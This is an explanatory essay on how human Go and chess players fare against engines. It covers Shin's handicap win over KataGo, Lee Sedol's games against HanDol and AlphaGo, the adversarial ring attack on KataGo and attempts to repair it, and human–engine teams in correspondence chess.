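The organizers had also not fully used KataGo's settings for handicap games. In ordinary self-play, both sides run the same number of simulations, so the network learns to evaluate moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply strongly. An engine that starts 18 points behind then rates nearly every move as losing, which gives it little basis for choosing moves that are hard to answer. KataGo's developers therefore also trained it in games where one side searched more deeply than the other. In these games, the stronger side learns to play aggressive moves that a perfect opponent would punish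 but a weaker one often won't.

Morse says the handicap mode was off in the match. That makes the third move of the first game hard to explain, since it looked exactly like a move from that mode. KataGo's search has a small random element that could have produced the move, but Morse considers this extremely unlikely.

Two stones therefore seems about the right handicap for close, slow games between Shin and a restricted KataGo. Go players used to say that a top professional would need three stones against a perfect opponent. Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone, about 14 points, of perfect play, and probably within half a stone. The old and new estimates are surprisingly consistent, although neither rests on much evidence.

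The sponsors plan to hold a similar match every year and gradually strengthen KataGo. If Shin gets two stones again next year but KataGo plays in handicap mode and can search during his turns, the result will show how much this year's restrictions on KataGo helped him.

### Using an engine's lessons against it

Live in the Future describes Shin's victory as a break with everything engines had taught him. It quotes him as saying that he had simply copied AI moves, which led to heavy fighting and easy losses, and that the series taught him to build the board in his own style. However, he lost the first game after starting too cautiously, and although he gave up the heavy fighting, he kept much of what he had learned from engines. In the second game, for example, he relied on a corner sequence whose complications he had learned from KataGo.

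The flying dagger shows how memory can help against an engine. Finding every move of the sequence at the board would be very hard for a human, and professionals still make mistakes in it against each other. Shin already knew the correct moves, so he could play at the engine's level in that part of the game. KataGo's evaluation doesn't account for what its opponent has memorized, so Shin's preparation could not lead it to avoid the corner.

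This was useful preparation but not evidence of understanding. His choice of that joseki for that game was a better sign of judgment, because his reason for choosing it was not part of the engine's evaluation. KataGo can rate two joseki as equal even though one leaves the board open and the other fills it. Shin knew that he was more likely to keep his lead on a full board.

He also used a weakness in how engines play when losing. He told The Korea Economic Daily that AI is "too perfect", because even when it is behind it won't try moves that are unlikely to work. He is right about KataGo's ordinary settings, but its handicap mode exists to correct this weakness, so it may not help him next time.

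Morse also claims that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was better at judging the final positions. He says Shin could correctly read out two variations, one that left him eight points ahead and one that left him nine ahead, but couldn't tell which was better. This is only one strong teacher's opinion, but Shin said something similar seven years earlier. After losing to HanDol, a South Korean engine, in January 2019, he told Aju News that there had been "a big difference in judgment". If both are right, judgment is still the largest difference between Shin and the engines, despite daily training with them.

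The match is weak evidence of whether Shin can tell when an engine is wrong. With a lead of 18 points, he could win even if all of KataGo's evaluations were correct, as long as he lost points slowly enough to stay ahead.

Players can also defer to an engine during a game. According to 羊城晚报, when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, professionals assume that it has already found an answer and avoid testing the move. That is usually wise, but an engine's mistake may go unpunished because the opponent takes it for a deep move.

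### Lee Sedol's games against HanDol

Lee Sedol ended his career in December 2019 with three games against NHN's engine HanDol. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He then lost an even game and a third game with the same handicap as the first, The Korea Times reported in *Go master Lee Se-dol drops to AI player in final career game*. HanDol had beaten five of South Korea's best players in January 2019.

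Lee's two stones were worth less than Shin's, because he had to give HanDol the full 7.5 points of komi. By Morse's estimate of the handicap, this reduced his head start from about 18.5 points to 11.5. His one win also came about differently, after HanDol missed a simple tactic that let him capture three important stones and its position collapsed. Many amateurs would have seen the capture. HanDol's training may not have prepared it well for handicap positions, which never arise when an engine plays itself from an empty board.

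Lee's one win in two games with two stones and Shin's two wins in three are weak evidence that humans have gained ground, because Lee had already announced his retirement, had a smaller head start than Shin, and played a different engine. A better reason to be impressed by Shin's result is that he won without the help of a blunder like HanDol's.

### Move 78

Lee had found an error in an engine before, in the fourth game of his 2016 match against AlphaGo, which led 3–0. On move 78, he placed a white stone between two black ones in the center. AlphaGo answered badly and then made several moves that even amateurs recognized as poor.

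Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake had come on move 79. Its value network still estimated about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87, even though AlphaGo was already losing.

Later analysis found that Black could have refuted Lee's move 78 with accurate play, but AlphaGo misjudged the resulting position. Lee said afterwards that it was the only move he could see. He did not know AlphaGo's evaluation and had no particular reason to think it was wrong. The game shows that a professional could set a problem that the 2016 engine failed to solve, which is different from recognizing that an engine's evaluation is wrong.

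Still, Lee had no help. He looked for the most difficult continuation in a bad position, and AlphaGo erred in the kind of fight that professionals study throughout their careers. Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help his team identify weaknesses, according to Fortune. The same approach no longer worked against the improved AlphaGo that won its 60 online games the following January.

### A weakness that another program found

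In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur one level below the country's top amateur ranking, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He received no handicap stones and no computer help during the games. Pelrine beat KataGo three years before Shin, who received two handicap stones, but PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* credits Shin with being the first human to defeat it.

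Pelrine was not a better player than the professionals who lose to KataGo. He had learned a trick from a program that the research organization FAR AI had trained only to beat KataGo. It played more than a million games to find KataGo's blind spots, its chief executive Adam Gleave explained, as the reporter Choi Seung-woo recounts in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. The trick works as follows:

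1. The attacker builds a small living group in an area where KataGo has many stones.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while playing elsewhere to draw KataGo's moves away.
4. KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses the whole ring and usually the game.

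A common explanation is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from each stone to its neighbors. In a ring of stones, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same source of safety twice. Self-play did not correct the fault because both copies of KataGo undervalued the plan of creating such a ring and then capturing it, and so would seldom try it.

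The attacking program plays bad Go by normal standards. Even a middling human player could counter its moves, according to *Champion Model Is No Go*. Pelrine said that a human would easily have noticed the danger KataGo missed, and that an intermediate amateur could learn the method with some work.

Professionals would probably not have found this weakness without help. By late 2022 they had trained with superhuman engines for five years, and there is no sign that any of them had won games this way. The plan fails against any competent human, so professionals preparing for tournaments would never practise it. Ordinary games rarely lead to such positions, so reviewing them with an engine wouldn't reveal the fault either.

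Recognizing the error is far easier than finding it. A professional who was shown a nearly surrounded ring, along with KataGo's high estimate of its chance of winning, would see at once that the ring was about to die. Professionals could therefore notice a wrong evaluation, but they had no occasion to do so. Testing this ability requires positions that the engine evaluates wrongly, and so far other programs have been the best at producing them.

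### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training, and the new version dealt with the original attack much better. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine and Gleave, then tested this defense and two others by training new attacking programs against each one.

| Defense | Games won by the new attacker |
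|---|---|
| Training on positions that people had built from the known attack | 91% |
| Training attacker and defender against each other in many rounds | 81% |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design | 78% |

Each time, a new attacker beat the defended engine in most games. Most of the effective attacks were new versions of the ring. The defended engines had learned to handle the examples they had seen, but not what makes a ring vulnerable in general. A human who understood why the first ring died would probably not fall for the second, even if its shape was different.

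Morse said in August 2026 that the obvious forms of the attack no longer work against KataGo, because its developers keep training it on positions where it goes wrong. He gave no test results. The repaired version of 2023 also resisted the attacks known at the time and then lost to new ones, so the current version may have similar weaknesses that nobody has looked for recently. Morse believes many other weaknesses exist. He suspects that the ring became famous because people could understand it, and that most of the remaining weaknesses are too complicated for people to use.

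Shin did not use the attack in July 2026, according to Morse. A victory with it would have told spectators nothing about his Go.

Professionals do contradict engines on a smaller scale. In commentaries on his championship games, Shin has sometimes explained why he thinks KataGo's recommended move is an error and another move is correct. Morse says such mistakes aren't hard to find for someone who really understands the position. They typically lose a fraction of a point, not the whole game as the ring does. Shin's claims would be fairly easy to check by letting the engine search his move for much longer and seeing whether its evaluation changes. If it usually did, that would be direct evidence that the world's best player can catch an engine's mistakes without another program's help.

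### The hardest Go problem

Engines have also struggled with positions that people composed to be difficult. The *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a collection of Go problems that the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713. Problem 120 covers the whole board and involves a huge capturing race, in which a move in one corner can decide a fight on the other side many moves later. Professionals and amateurs have argued about the solution for decades. Three amateurs, Thomas Redecker, Harry Fearnley and Joachim Meinhardt, spent years on it and published a detailed analysis.

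Ordinary KataGo could not solve the problem. The position looks nothing like those that arise in self-play, and the key moves look so bad at first that the search hardly examines them. In 2019 David Wu trained a special version of the program on the problem, using games that started from its positions instead of an empty board. After this training, KataGo's analysis matched much of the solution people had worked out and included possible improvements. Wu described the project in *Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World*, on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street.

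A person composed the position, and others noticed that the engine's first evaluation of it could not be trusted. Wu could check whether the special training had worked by comparing the program's answers with their published analysis. Otherwise, he would have had only the program's own evaluation to go by. Once the program had learned the position, though, it could correct mistakes made by people who had studied it for years.

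Problem 120 also shows that catching an engine's error can take years of analysis. Lee posed his problem at the board in one afternoon. The analysts of problem 120 had unlimited time, could move the stones and could consult each other, but they still made mistakes that the retrained engine exposed. Few professionals would spend years on one position, especially one that will never occur in a tournament.

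Users of KataGo now do similar work on a smaller scale. Members of an online computer Go community collect positions that the program misreads, usually complicated ones where the question is whether a group can survive. The developers then train KataGo on these positions, which makes it stronger and its remaining errors harder to find.

### Correspondence chess and human–engine teams

In correspondence chess, players send each other their moves and can take days over each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. A player can leave a program running overnight, compare several engines and follow a line for thirty moves before deciding. If people can still add something to an engine's play, they have the best chance of doing so under these conditions.

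Top correspondence chess events now end almost entirely in draws. Human analysts could still be improving on the engines' moves without winning more games, because chess is very probably a draw with good play, and the result changes only if someone makes a mistake large enough to lose. A player who improves an engine's evaluation from −0.30 to −0.10 has found a better move, but the game is a draw either way.

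The results are also limited because every player has an engine. If each player improves on the engine's play by the same small amount, the results won't show it. To measure the human contribution, organizers would need to enter some engines without human direction, on the same hardware and with the same time. They would also need starting positions in which one side is already close to losing, so that small improvements decide more games. Tournaments between engines already use such positions to avoid too many draws.

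People clearly contributed to human–engine teams when engines were weaker. Garry Kasparov organized the first serious match between such teams in León in 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in rapid games without computers shortly before. Much of his advantage disappeared when both players had an engine to check tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs. They used three ordinary computers and defeated teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they directed their machines.

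Cramton and Stephen knew which program to trust in which kind of position and where to make it look deeper, so they didn't need to play better chess than the grandmasters. This skill helped a lot in 2005, when engines still had weaknesses that experienced users knew. Chess engines have since become so much stronger that a player who overrules one during an ordinary game will usually choose a worse move.

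Engines still misjudge some positions, such as fortresses, in which the side with less material arranges its pieces so that the opponent can't break through. An engine can show an advantage of two pawns for dozens of moves because its search never reaches the eventual draw, while an experienced analyst may see that no plan wins. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, databases of solved endgames can confirm who is right. This is therefore one of the few areas where researchers could test players' objections to engines against a known result.

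### When it pays to question an engine

A person can be useful without being a better judge than the engine, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an engine makes a serious error in 5 of every 1,000 positions. An expert notices three of the five but also objects to 2% of the engine's correct moves, or about 20. Only 3 of the expert's roughly 23 objections are right, or 13%.

If the expert replaces the engine's move at every objection, three moves get better and up to 20 get worse, so the expert would do more harm than good. But if each objection only makes the engine search that position for an extra hour, the 20 mistaken ones only add search time, and the longer search may correct some of the three real errors. These searches would take 23 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to search all 1,000 positions for an extra hour each.

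This works only if more searching can reveal the error, as it often would in a complicated fight. It might not help with the ring, because KataGo's error came from the network that evaluates every position in the search, and Pelrine's group found that very long searches did not reliably prevent it. In such a case, a person has to prove the engine wrong by playing the position out until the stones are captured.
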